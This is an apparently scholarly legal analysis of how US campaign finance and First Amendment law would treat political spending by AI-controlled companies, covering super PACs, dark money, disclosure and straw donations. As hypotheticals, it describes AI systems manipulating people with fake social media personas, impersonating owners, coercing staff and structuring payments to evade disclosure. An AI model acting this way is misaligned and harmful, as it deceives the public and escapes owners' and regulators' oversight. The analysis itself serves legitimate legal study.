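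The listeners' argument also assumes that listeners can judge what they hear. In *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, University of Denver law professor Michael Siebecker imagines a case where they cannot. Consultants for Fun Guns, a gun manufacturer with falling sales, use an AI system called Ethel to find a remedy. Ethel predicts that racism, nationalism and fear of government will sell guns. It profiles individual consumers, then creates fake people on social media who befriend them and stir up those feelings without mentioning the company's products.

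Siebecker concludes that giving corporations the same political speech rights as people is incompatible with "human sovereignty" once AI takes over their management. He wants courts to at least reduce those rights. His example supports a narrower conclusion. Humans run Fun Guns and hired the consultants, so a rule against fake identities would apply, but a rule aimed at AI-controlled companies might not. If corporations lost their rights for using AI to shape messages, few large ones would keep them. His concern about sovereignty is stronger in a case he only sketches, a business that AI systems own and operate without effective human oversight. He writes that such businesses are already possible. Under current law, an AI cannot own a company, though it may be able to run one that nobody owns.

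The argument is less direct for the freight broker's $200,000 gift to a super PAC, because voters hear the super PAC's advertisement, which people may have written. Since *SpeechNow*, the appeals court decision behind super PACs, courts have protected such gifts on the ground that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, and that reasoning does not depend on who runs the donor.

### The rule against picking speakers

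A ban on election spending by AI-controlled companies would treat one class of speakers worse than others, which Kennedy said the government may not do. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that burden political speech, so the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. *Citizens United* rules out several interests that a legislature might cite, including preventing the distorting effect of corporate wealth and protecting shareholders who disagree with the message.

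Stevens called the rule against distinguishing between speakers a "glittering generality". Kennedy accepted that the government may restrict the speech of students, prisoners, soldiers and civil servants, though he justified those restrictions by the needs of schools, prisons, the military and government service. He also declined to decide whether the government has a compelling interest in limiting foreign influence on elections. A legislature could argue that voters have a similar interest in keeping elections among humans. This is probably the best defense of a ban because it does not depend on *Austin*.

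Scalia's version of the rule looks broader, since he wrote that the First Amendment protects "speech" and gives no basis for excluding any category of speaker. But he listed only individuals, partnerships of individuals, and associations of individuals, incorporated or not, all of which include people. A judge could therefore refuse protection to a zero-member LLC without departing from his list. A company with human owners and an AI decision-maker still fits the list, so a ban on its political spending would be much harder to defend.

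A legislature might do better to regulate how companies decide on political spending, for example by requiring a human officer to review and approve each payment. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy held that allowing corporations to speak through PACs did not make the ban on corporate political spending constitutional, because a PAC is a separate association from the corporation. A human-approval rule would burden speech less because the company could still speak in its own name. But it would do little about human fronts, who could sign the approvals.

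### What judges have said about AI and speech

Judges have begun to discuss AI and the First Amendment in cases about other subjects. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate users' posts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority that platforms can be exercising speech rights when they choose which posts to show. In a separate opinion, she questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful and should be removed. She also described corporations as composed of human beings who have First Amendment rights.

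Barrett's question closely fits the freight broker, whose owner may also have handed a decision to software with only a general instruction. But she was writing only for herself, and she did not answer the question. Her doubt also matters more for content moderation than for an election advertisement, because removing a post is protected only if the removal expresses something, whereas an advertisement urging people to vote for a senator plainly expresses something.

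*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, reports that the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects "speech, not just human speakers". Judge Anne Conway replied in 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", which, as Ehrett points out, is not the same as ruling that it isn't speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages. The ruling came early in the case and dealt with private conversations, so it has little bearing on election spending.

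Ehrett, a lawyer who formerly worked at the Federal Trade Commission, thinks AI is most likely to gain something like free speech rights through corporations. A company is already a legal person, so its lawyers can argue that whatever its AI produces is the company's speech. He considers this the cleanest route to AI personhood in practice, but he opposes it. He argues that courts should treat AI as a tool and not let its output gain First Amendment protection through the company that owns it. He concedes that the case law is generally moving in the companies' favor.

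Calling AI a tool may not have the effect Ehrett wants. A printing press is also a tool, but that is no reason to deny protection to what a company prints with it. If the freight broker's AI is only an instrument, the political message belongs to the company that used it, which is what the company would want a court to find. Ehrett's account also assumes that the company controls the AI. When the AI controls the company instead, it is harder to believe that the message is really the company's own.

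He also considers whether an AI could claim rights based on its own abilities, as lawyers argued for two chimpanzees in New York. The court rejected the chimpanzees' claim partly because they could not bear legal duties. The same objection would block most claims by an AI in its own name, but it has less force against a company, which can pay fines, answer lawsuits and lose its charter. An AI with political aims therefore has another reason to act through a company.

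### Requiring disclosure instead of banning the spending

A law requiring companies to disclose an AI's role would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring disclosure of who had paid for political messages. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed because he feared retaliation against donors. Justice Powell had written in *Bellotti* that voters may consider "the source and credibility of the advocate", and that the government may require advertisers to identify themselves to help voters do this.

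On this reasoning, the public's interest in hearing an AI-controlled company is also a reason to disclose that an AI controls it. A voter might weigh the freight broker's advertisement differently if she knew that software had chosen the senator. The company could object that existing rules identify the spender, while a rule requiring this disclosure would reveal how the company makes decisions. A court might take that objection seriously, since the majority left room for challenges to disclosure rules in particular cases. The rule would also depend on distinguishing an AI that decides from one that advises, and companies with human fronts would have a strong incentive to say that theirs only advised.

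## Which political payments could the company make, and what would the public record show?

The freight broker's tax status largely determines whether it may give money to a senator's campaign. A company that pays tax as a corporation may not give anything to candidates for Congress, but it may spend unlimited sums on its own advertisements and on contributions to super PACs and dark money groups. An LLC that has not chosen corporate tax treatment may give candidates small amounts, which the public record will list under its owners' names. The rules are the same whether a manager or an AI system chose the payment, and the public reports have no space to record which one did.

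### Gifts to federal candidates and parties

A federal statute, 52 U.S.C. 30118, bans corporations from contributing to federal candidates and parties. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *FEC v. Beaumont* (2003), where an anti-abortion non-profit had argued that advocacy groups should be exempt. The Court reasoned that the ban limits corruption, protects people whose money a corporation might spend on candidates they oppose, and stops donors from using corporations to exceed their own contribution limits. The last reason applies well to AI-controlled companies, since software could set up a hundred companies almost as easily as one.

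LLCs can sometimes avoid the ban. According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, the agency treats an LLC as a corporation if the LLC has chosen to be taxed as one or has publicly traded shares. It treats other LLCs as partnerships, which may contribute within the limits for individuals, currently $3,500 per election to a candidate, $5,000 a year to a PAC and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Primary and general elections count separately, so one donor can give a candidate up to $7,000 over a normal campaign.

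### Whose name goes on an LLC's gift

When an LLC counts as a partnership, the FEC attributes each of its contributions to both the company and its members, under the regulation in the eCFR's *Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees*. Each member's share of a contribution normally matches her share of the profits, so if she takes 30 percent of the profits, $300 of a $1,000 contribution counts against her personal limit. The company must send the campaign a written notice of the shares, but the FEC does not require the members to sign it. A member who leaves the business to its software could therefore appear in federal records as a donor to a candidate she has never heard of.

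If an LLC has one human member and has not chosen corporate tax treatment, the campaign attributes the gift to that member alone, and the company's name does not appear in the public record. The FEC's *Sample Donor Response Form for Contribution by LLCs* has lines for her name, address, occupation, employer and signature. If an AI chose the senator and the amount, the public would see an ordinary gift from a woman who owns a freight business. The gift would also count toward her contribution limit, so an AI could not give more by having her form twenty such companies.

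The owner can change this result by choosing to have the company taxed as a corporation. The company can then no longer give to candidates, but when it gives to a super PAC, the report lists the company instead of her.

The regulation does not address an LLC with no members, such as the one Bayern proposes. If the company is taxed as a corporation, it can presumably give to super PACs under its own name like any other corporation. If it is not, the FEC would have to treat it as a partnership without partners. The company must tell the recipient how to attribute the contribution, but it would have nobody to name. On a plain reading, it could not meet this requirement and so could not lawfully contribute.

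A founder could try to solve this by choosing corporate tax treatment before she withdraws. But the tax rules also assume that a company has at least one owner, so it is uncertain whether her choice would still apply after she left. Bayern's fallback, two LLCs that own each other, would not solve the problem under the partnership rules either, because each company's gift would be attributable to the other and tracing the money would never lead to a human.

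Delaware's proposed AIC could raise a similar problem. If the FEC classed it as an LLC, and Delaware later allowed humans to own AICs outside the trial, a super PAC's report might list a gift from an AIC with one human member under her name alone. During the trial, the member would be another company, and the report should list both names.

In a 2022 statement quoted by the LobbyComply Blog, four FEC commissioners said these attribution rules cover gifts to super PACs as well as to candidates. In 2024, four commissioners said they would ordinarily pursue an LLC that failed to supply the right names, but excuse one that corrected the problem within 30 days. They would dismiss complaints against a committee that had made its best efforts to find out the names. They noted that this approach does not depend on anyone's intentions. That makes it easier to apply to a company run by software, but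 it establishes only who owns the LLC.

### A PAC funded by employees

A corporation may pay its PAC's running costs, but the money for candidates must come from individuals, mainly shareholders, executives and managers, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. The PAC can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $5,000 once it qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee. To qualify, it needs more than 50 contributors, among other things, so a small freight broker might never reach the higher limit.

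No rule appears to prevent an AI from choosing which candidates the PAC supports. The PAC must have a treasurer, who is legally responsible for authorizing its spending and filing its reports, but she could act as a human front and approve the software's choices. The PAC's dependence on willing human donors limits how useful it is to an AI-controlled company. A company with no shareholders and few staff has hardly anyone to ask for money, and if it repays its staff for their gifts, those gifts become straw donations.

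The PAC's name must include the company's name, and its reports identify individuals who give more than $200 in a year. The reports would show that the freight broker's sales director gave $1,000 and that the PAC supported the senator, but not that software had picked the senator.

### The company's own advertisements

A corporation may not give a senator $3,500, but it may spend $3 million on advertisements urging people to vote for her, as long as it does not cooperate with her campaign or act on the campaign's request or suggestion. On a plain reading, this condition also covers conversations with software. If the senator's staff suggested an advertisement to the broker's AI system and the company ran it, the company would be making an illegal contribution, even if none of its officers knew about the exchange.

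The advertisement must state who paid for it. The company's report to the FEC gives the candidate, the date, the amount and the business paid, and someone must certify that the spending was independent. A human officer could truthfully sign this certification even if she had no part in choosing the candidate.

Some political advertising does not appear in the FEC's records. The broker could pay for a digital advertisement that praises the senator's trucking bill without urging anyone to vote for her. The advertisement would not be an independent expenditure, and the reporting rule for advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election covers only broadcast, cable and satellite.

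Petry (2026) writes in *Money in Politics Roundup* that FEC rules also do not cover payments to social media influencers. More than a quarter of digital content creators reported being approached about promoting political content during the 2024 election. An AI system could plausibly handle these payments with little human help, since finding influencers, agreeing on terms and paying them can all happen online.

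### Super PACs and the ban on federal contractors

Federal law once capped an individual's gifts to a political committee at $5,000 a year, even if the committee only spent independently of candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), a federal appeals court lifted the cap for such committees, now known as super PACs. *Citizens United* had held that independent spending does not give rise to corruption, and the appeals court applied the same reasoning to gifts that pay only for that spending. The case concerned gifts from individuals, but the FEC extended the result to corporations and unions later that year.

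The broker's $200,000 gift is therefore lawful, unless the company does business with the federal government. Another statute, 52 U.S.C. 30119, bars federal contractors from contributing to candidates, parties or political committees, including super PACs. The FEC applies the ban from the start of contract negotiations until the company completes the work. If the broker arranges freight for the Army, it may not give to super PACs during that period, though its owner may give from her personal funds.

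If an AI made political payments without checking the company's contracts, the company could violate the contractor ban. An AI that controlled two companies could avoid the ban more easily by keeping the government work in one and making the political payments from the other. The FEC might then ask whether the companies were really separate, and whether the one making the payments had its own money.

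### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

Political parties have long been able to spend unlimited sums on advertisements independently of their candidates. Until June 2026, federal law limited what parties could spend in coordination with candidates. For a Senate candidate, the national party's limit ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down these limits 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

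The Supreme Court's decision on party spending does not give corporations a new way to spend. A corporation still may not give to a party's federal campaign funds or coordinate its spending with the senator. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion states that the decision does not address the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political-Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits*, a legal summary published by Mondaq, confirms that super PACs and politically active non-profits must still work separately from campaigns.

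The decision matters more for an LLC that counts as a partnership, because its gifts to a party can now do more to help a particular candidate. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that a donor could give a party as much as half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 given directly to the candidate. The party would have to keep control of the money, because the law treats a gift the donor earmarks for a candidate as a gift to that candidate. The LLC's owners would still appear as donors, and the gifts would count against their own limits.

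Kavanaugh wrote that the only legitimate reason to restrict campaign finances is to prevent corruption or its appearance, and that corruption means exchanging money for official acts. That view weakens some of the Court's reasons in *Beaumont*, so a challenge to the ban on corporate contributions may now have a better chance. A law barring AI-controlled companies from election spending would also be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a risk of corruption or persuade the Court to accept another interest, such as the one behind the foreign-national ban.

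The majority was more favorable to disclosure, reasoning that the internet lets the public see large contributions quickly, which helps deter corruption. For an AI-controlled company, that benefit depends on what the reports contain.

### What a report contains and leaves out

When a super PAC receives $200,000 from a corporation, its report to the FEC gives the corporation's name and address, the date and the amount. The report does not list the corporation's owners or directors, the officer who approved the payment, or the reason for it. If the donor is an individual, the report also gives the donor's occupation and employer.

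The recipient committee files this report. The four FEC commissioners acknowledged in 2024 that a committee is unlikely to be familiar with the structure and tax status of a company that gives it money. It is even less likely to know how the company makes decisions. A super PAC could follow every rule, ask every question on the FEC's sample form, and still have no reason to suspect that an AI decided to make the contribution.

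Voters sometimes cannot learn even the donor's name until after the election. Petry describes a new super PAC that spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie in the last weeks of his 2026 Kentucky primary and did not have to report its donors until after the vote. An AI system that tracked filing deadlines could time a payment the same way, as human consultants already do.

Voters may not be able to guess the donor from the advertisement either. In a New York congressional primary the same year, super PACs funded by the AI industry ran advertisements about immigration and health care but none about AI. The freight broker's money might likewise pay for advertisements unrelated to trucking.

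### Dark money groups

If the broker gives its $200,000 to a social welfare non-profit, the broker's name will probably stay off the public record. The non-profit can buy political advertisements itself as long as politics is not its main activity. Federal law can require it to name donors who gave specifically to pay for election spending, but a donor can usually avoid being named by giving for the group's general purposes.

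The Brennan Center, a policy institute that supports fuller disclosure, also counts spending by shell companies as dark money, and says the secrecy does not make the spending illegal. An AI-controlled LLC with an uninformative name could therefore be a source of dark money. If the LLC were taxed as a corporation and gave to a super PAC, the super PAC would report the LLC's name, but the FEC's records would not show who was behind it.

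In their 2024 statement, the FEC commissioners said they would act in appropriate cases where someone used a corporate LLC to hide the true contributor. That warning is aimed at donors who pass their own money through a company. It less clearly applies to a freight broker that spends its own earnings as an AI directs, because the company is the true source of the money.

Candidates in close races can depend heavily on money from groups that do not disclose their donors. By Petry's count, such groups supplied 36 percent of the $49.4 million raised by super PACs supporting three candidates in the 2026 Texas Senate race.

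### State candidates and ballot measures

Each state sets its own rules on gifts to candidates for state office. Some ban corporate gifts, others limit them, and a few have allowed unlimited amounts. The company's tax status may therefore matter less in a race for governor than in a race for the U.S. Senate. The candidate's reports will generally name the company.

California requires more disclosure about some LLCs. When an LLC has spent enough to qualify as a major donor or an independent spender, a committee that receives $100 or more from it must report the full legal names of the company and its "responsible officer," according to the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reporting Contributions from Limited Liability Companies*. This comes closer to identifying who made the decision than anything in a federal donor report. If the company has a human front, the officer named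 would probably be the front, but a journalist could at least ask her why the company made the contribution.

Spending on ballot measures is the least restricted option. *Bellotti* protects a company's right to spend on them, and in 1981 the Supreme Court also struck down a limit on contributions to committees that campaign for or against them. The broker could spend its whole treasury on a referendum on road tolls. State law usually requires committees to name their donors, but the money may first pass through a group that keeps its own donors secret. Petry reports that nearly $100 million in dark money went into a 2026 Virginia referendum on redistricting.

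### Laws that trace money to its original source

A few states require political groups to trace donations back beyond the most recent donor. Arizona voters adopted one of the most detailed of these laws, Proposition 211, in 2022. It covers groups that spend more than $50,000 in donations on media in a statewide campaign, or more than $25,000 in another campaign, during one election cycle.

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) describes how it works:

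1. The group tells its donors that it may use their money for campaign media. Unless a donor consents sooner, the group must wait 21 days before using the money, and the donor can refuse.
2. The group reports the original source of every contribution above $5,000, along with intermediaries that passed on more than that amount.
3. Its advertisements name the three largest original donors.

Suppose the freight broker gives $200,000 to a non-profit, which passes it to a second group that buys television advertisements in the race for Arizona governor. Federal-style reporting might show the public only the non-profit's name, but under Proposition 211 the second group should name the broker.

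The tracing would then stop at the broker. The law defines original money as personal money or business income, and the broker earned its money by arranging freight. On a plain reading, the broker is the original source, regardless of how software used those earnings. If an AIC paid its profits to a parent company and the parent made the gift, the tracing might stop at the parent, because the profits could count as the parent's business income.

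The Arizona court pointed out other gaps. The law does not apply to a company that buys campaign media with its own money, though other Arizona rules require the company to identify itself in the advertisement. A donor of money has to reveal its own sources only if the group asks in writing, and the law does not expressly require the group to ask.

Proposition 211 has survived its main court challenges so far and remains in force. A federal judge rejected a free speech challenge in 2024, according to KJZZ's *2022 Arizona 'dark money' law survives 1st federal court challenge* (2024). On June 29, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to strike down the whole law under the state constitution, with three of the seven justices dissenting in part. It allowed two non-profits and two anonymous donors to continue arguing that the law violates their own right to speak freely, so they could still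 win an exemption.

Congress has passed no equivalent for federal races. The proposed DISCLOSE Act would require all groups that spend on federal campaigns to name their major donors. Petry writes that the House has passed such measures several times, but they have not become law. The act would close much of the disclosure gap that dark money groups create, though it would probably reveal only the company's name, not the AI's role.

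### How much money takes these routes

Corporate political spending has grown quickly. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted about $737 million for the 2026 midterms by late October, 60 percent more than in 2024, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms*. That implies about $460 million for 2024. The figure was $12.8 million in 2010. Cryptocurrency, online betting and large technology companies supplied more than half of the 2026 total.

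According to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, these figures cover gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and to hybrid PACs, which combine a super PAC with an ordinary PAC. They exclude any corporate gifts to dark money groups.

Estimates of undisclosed money are larger and less certain. Petry puts dark money in the 2024 federal races at $1.9 billion or more, nearly double the previous record, set in 2020. For the 2026 midterms, Popular Information's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) counts money from non-profits that do not disclose their donors, using reports filed up to about two weeks before the election. The two totals cover different spending, so the lower one does not mean that dark money fell. Petry's includes shell companies and some online advertising, while Popular Information's leaves out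 digital and postal advertising that does not urge a vote for or against a candidate. By Popular Information's method, the 2026 total was more than six times the 2018 total.

The broker's $200,000 gift would be less than 0.03 percent of the corporate money that Public Citizen counted in 2026, and neither its size nor its route would make it stand out.

### The routes compared

The table covers an American-owned company with no federal contracts. The last column would not hold for an AIC where the record shows the company's name, because the name would reveal that an AI manages it.

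| Route | Lawful? | Limit | Name on the public record | Would AI control be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a federal candidate or party from a company that pays tax as a corporation | No | Not applicable | None, if the company obeys the ban | Not applicable |
| The same gift from an LLC that counts as a partnership or has one human owner | Yes, if its members may contribute | $3,500 per election to a candidate; $44,300 a year to a national party committee | The sole human owner, or the LLC and its members | No |
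| Corporate PAC | Yes, with individuals' own money | $3,500 or $5,000 per election to a candidate | The PAC, including the company's name, and its larger donors | No |
| The company's own independent expenditure | Yes | None | The company | No |
| Gift to a super PAC | Yes | None | The company, its sole human owner, or the LLC and its members | No |
| Gift to a dark money group | Yes | None | Usually only the group | No |
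| Gift to a state candidate | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Usually the company; in California, sometimes an officer too | No |
| Spending on a ballot measure | Yes | None | Usually the company, unless it gives through a dark money group | No |

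## What is the legal position of the human who signs for the AI?

A human front who signs a lawful payment from her company does not break federal election law by signing it, even if she knows that software chose the recipient. Her legal risk begins when the public record names the wrong donor. Federal law forbids political gifts in someone else's name, and the ban covers both the person who lends her name and the person who supplies the money. Under company law, she is also expected to use her own judgment, but if she doesn't, often nobody has both a reason and a right to complain.

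### The ban on giving in another's name

Under the straw-donation ban, 52 U.S.C. 30122, no person may make a contribution in another person's name, knowingly let someone use their name for such a contribution, or knowingly accept one (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Contributions in name of another prohibited*, 2014). "Knowingly" does not apply to making the contribution, so on a plain reading a donor can break that part of the law without realizing it.

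The eCFR's *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions* gives the examples of a donor who passes on someone else's money without disclosing the source and a donor who gives her own money but names someone else as the source. The rule also used to cover anyone who knowingly helped with such a gift. The FEC deleted that clause in 2023, after a federal judge in Utah ruled in *FEC v. Swallow* (2018) that the agency had no authority to add it.

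A "person" in federal election law is an individual, partnership, committee, association, corporation, labor organization, or any other organization or group of persons, according to LegalFix's *§ 100.10*. An LLC counts as an organization. The list does not mention AI, and "individual" is unlikely to cover it. The Supreme Court said in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that the word ordinarily means a human being, and a federal appeals court relied on that in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) to rule that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. No court appears to have decided whether an AI can be an "individual" under election law.

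If an AI is not a person, it cannot violate the ban. It cannot be the hidden donor either, because the ban applies only when the true contributor is another person.

### Who is the true source?

One could still argue that a gift really comes from whoever decided to make it. The FEC's lawyers once took a similar view. According to a 2016 *Statement of Reasons* by Commissioners Petersen, Hunter and Goodman about gifts from companies with few owners, the lawyers first asked who had "direction or control" over the money, but later stopped treating that as decisive. The commissioners presumed this was because someone always has direction or control in such a company.

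To identify straw donors, courts have looked at both who supplied the money and who gave the instructions. The FEC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), in which a federal appeals court described a straw donor as someone who acts at the original source's direction and uses the source's funds. An AI can direct a gift but has no funds of its own to give. If the freight broker earned the money, the broker is the true source of the gift, even if an AI chose which senator would receive it.

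A 1989 FEC explanation, which the plaintiffs in that case quote, describes the true source more broadly, as the person who initiates a plan to contribute or plays a significant part in it. This test fits the role of a controlling AI better than any other, but it too refers to a person. It could still apply to a founder who designed the plan and left software to carry it out.

### When the company gives its own money

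Suppose the broker sends its $200,000 to a super PAC in its own name and an officer authorizes the transfer. The super PAC accurately reports the broker as the donor. Neither the broker nor the officer has broken the straw-donation ban, even if an AI controls the broker.

The officer's signature matters more if the payment is illegal. The law against corporate gifts to federal candidates also forbids officers and directors from consenting to them. An officer who approved a $3,500 gift from the corporation to the senator's campaign could be personally liable, even if she had only approved the software's proposal.

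A front who cannot explain a lawful payment may also attract suspicion. Starting in October 2012, William Rose's company and its subsidiary gave $12,075,000 to the super PAC FreedomWorks for America within about a month. A complaint alleged that the money came from a member of FreedomWorks' board and his family. Rose replied that the gifts were lawful and that the super PAC had correctly disclosed them. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, partly because Rose might not have controlled the gifts.

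Petersen and colleagues voted to dismiss the case, reasoning that earlier FEC decisions had not given companies fair notice that they could count as straw donors. In 2018, a federal court upheld the dismissal of three complaints about similar gifts from companies, according to *Court Upholds FEC Treatment of LLC Contributions*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

Investigators who found a human front would probably look for another human behind her, as the FEC's lawyers did with Rose. If they found only software and the company's own earnings, the AI's role would help her defense, because there would be no hidden donor.

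### When an officer gives from her salary

An officer may give to a senator's campaign from her own pay, up to the limit for individuals. The company paid her for her work, so the money is hers, and the campaign correctly reports her as the donor. This is true even if the AI suggested the gift and she agreed.

However, the company cannot legally force her to give, because FEC rules forbid corporations to obtain contributions through threats, such as the loss of a job. If the broker's AI emailed its staff that anyone who did not support the senator would lose shifts, the company would probably be responsible for the threat, since its own system sent it. Employees who gave in would not be straw donors, because they would be spending their own money.

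### When the company repays the officer

If the broker promises to repay the officer for her $3,500 gift and then does so, the company is the true source of the money. It has made a contribution in her name and has also broken the ban on corporate gifts to candidates. The officer has broken the law too, because she knowingly let the company use her name. The AI's control of the company does not excuse either of them.

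Calling the repayment a bonus is not a defense if its purpose is to fund the contribution. In *United States v. Whittemore* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Harvey Whittemore, a Nevada lobbyist who had given employees and relatives money that they used to contribute more than $130,000 to Senator Harry Reid's campaign. The court rejected his argument that the money was an unconditional gift and so belonged to the recipients. He received a two-year prison sentence.

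Companies can also settle with the FEC. The FEC's list of large civil penalties includes $288,000 from Cancer Treatment Centers of America and related respondents for prohibited corporate contributions in the name of another person. According to the agreement, two individuals, Stephen Bonner and Robert Mayo, also violated the straw-donation ban.

An AI could make repayment harder to prove. Suppose the software that sets the broker's bonuses learns that employees who support the senator help the company, and starts paying them more. Nobody has asked for a contribution or promised to repay one. In a 2023 statement that the FEC quotes in its brief, three commissioners said that a straw donation requires someone to knowingly solicit the contribution, and either advance the money or promise to repay it and then do so. The bonus system might meet neither condition, at least until employees worked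 out how it behaved. If the AI emailed them an offer of repayment, the case would be much easier to prove, because they would know whose money they were giving.

### When a second company hides the first

The broker could also move $200,000 into a newly formed LLC, taxed as a corporation, that then gives the money to a super PAC in the LLC's name. The broker would be making a straw donation, and the LLC would be breaking the law by knowingly letting the broker use its name.

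The second company is not always a straw donor, though. Petersen and colleagues asked whether someone had deliberately passed money through a company to avoid the reporting rules. They listed signs of a straw donor, such as a company having no income or genuine investment, or existing only to make political gifts.

Their approach can miss hidden donors. They cleared gifts of $875,000 from an LLC belonging to the musician Pras Michel, partly because it held his assets and received his income. In 2023, a jury convicted Michel at a trial where prosecutors accused him of spending a foreign financier's money on the 2012 election, including gifts to an outside political committee.

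The best-documented shell case involves Navatek, a Hawaii defense contractor now called PacMar Technologies. As a federal contractor, it could not lawfully give to a super PAC. Its chief executive, Martin Kao, told the head of a super PAC supporting Senator Susan Collins that he would set up a new LLC to make donations, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Major Victory*. The advocacy group's source is *The FBI Anti-Corruption Squad Was Circling Susan Collins* (Turton, Asher-Schapiro and colleagues, 2026). The LLC, which Kao's company named the Society of Young Women Scientists and Engineers, then gave $150,000.

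Three Navatek executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Kao received 33 months in prison for the illegal contributions and 87 months in a separate fraud case, according to WHYY's *U.S. Sen. Coons received, redirected donations from now-imprisoned contractor*. The FEC's *MUR #7690* records that PacMar agreed to pay a $325,000 civil penalty. The FEC did not penalize the super PAC.

The most relevant case for a human front is that of Jennifer Lam, whom the Campaign Legal Center named in its complaint as the shell company's manager. The FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the allegation against her and, in the same vote, found reason to believe that Navatek and the shell had knowingly and willfully broken the law. The public summary gives no reason for this, so the dismissal offers other nominal managers little assurance.

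Established organizations can also act as fronts. The FEC found probable cause to believe that the American Conservative Union had illegally passed $1.71 million from an LLC to a super PAC, according to CREW, the watchdog group that filed the complaint. An email showed that the union received $90,000 for its role. The union and two other groups agreed to pay $350,000.

These rules also apply when an AIC in Delaware's proposed trial distributes profits to its parent and the parent then makes a political gift. Profits that a subsidiary properly pays out belong to the parent, so the parent would normally be the true source of the gift. The answer could change if the AI paid out exactly $200,000 on the day of the gift and recorded in its log that it did so to keep "AIC" off the donor list. The FEC would then have evidence of a purpose to evade disclosure, but that purpose would be the software's.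 Delaware's presumption about an AI's intent would probably not bind a federal agency.

### What the human must know

The FEC can seek a civil penalty for an ordinary violation without proving that anyone meant to break the law. An older text of the enforcement statute, in ProPublica's *2 USC 437g(a)(12)(A)*, caps this penalty at a fixed sum or the amount of the contribution, whichever is greater. Higher penalties and criminal charges require a "knowing and willful" violation. The FEC generally reads this to mean that the person knew the relevant facts and knew that the law prohibited her conduct, even if she didn't know which statute she was breaking.

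Straw donations of more than $10,000 in a calendar year can bring up to two years in prison, and those of $25,000 or more can bring up to five. An officer who knew the company had repaid her but thought this was normal might owe a civil penalty without having committed a crime.

An AI could also arrange the repayments without any human understanding them. The company might still have violated the ban on contributions in other people's names, since the part that covers making them does not require knowledge. A criminal case would be much harder, because a corporation's guilty knowledge normally comes from its employees and agents, and no court appears to have treated an AI system's records as a company's state of mind in an election case. Prosecutors could more easily charge a founder who had told the software to evade the contribution limits, because federal law punishes someone who willfully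 causes another to commit a prohibited act. They would still have to persuade a court that this rule covers acts by software.

**False statements.** It is a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about something material to its work. A donor can also commit this crime by causing a campaign to file a false report, even if the campaign believes the report is true. In *United States v. Hsia* (1999), an appeals court let such charges proceed against a fundraiser accused of using straw donors reimbursed by a Buddhist temple.

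A human front has little reason to lie in an ordinary FEC report, which does not have to state who chose the recipient. Her risk rises if investigators question her. She may be committing a crime if she tells an FBI agent that she chose the recipient herself when she knows the AI did, even though it was lawful for the AI to choose.

**Conspiracy.** A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. In *United States v. Stevens* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a man could not conspire with a corporation that he alone owned and ran, because no other human took part. By the same reasoning, a front who cooperated only with an AI would probably not be in a conspiracy. She could still be guilty of the straw donation. An employee who knowingly accepted repayment would count as the second person needed for a conspiracy.

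Under the doctrine of **willful blindness**, someone who avoids the truth on purpose can count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, and a manager who never opens attachments because she is busy is probably just careless. She is probably willfully blind if she suspects that an attachment lists repayments to donors and asks the AI to stop sending such lists.

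Deliberate ignorance must also concern a fact that matters legally. A front's liability for a straw donation depends on whose money is in the account, not on whether her instructions come from software.

### The front who knows and the front who is mistaken

Two managers might receive the same emailed instruction to send $200,000 of the broker's own money to a super PAC, one knowing that an AI wrote it and the other believing it came from the company's human owner. Neither would make a straw donation by following it, because the broker would be both the true and the reported donor. If the instruction were instead to repay employees for their gifts to the senator, both managers would know the facts that make the payments illegal, so the second could not defend herself by proving that she thought the order came from a human.

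Her mistake matters more if she thinks the owner is hiding his personal money behind the company. She may then believe she is helping with a crime, although the money belongs to the broker and there is no straw donation. If there is no human on the other end of the emails, she has probably not joined a conspiracy either. But the company's bank records would have to support this version of events, and until they did, her messages to the supposed owner could look incriminating.

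She also has less reason to think the payment is authorized. A manager can usually follow an owner's lawful instructions, but an AI that impersonates the owner cannot give her his consent. If the owner never agreed to let software spend the money, he could object that nobody with authority approved the payment. The first manager can at least check whether the company's rules allow her to follow the AI. A stranger giving the mistaken manager instructions could also be a foreign national, and the law separately restricts foreign nationals' involvement in the decision.

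### Does approving everything breach an officer's duties?

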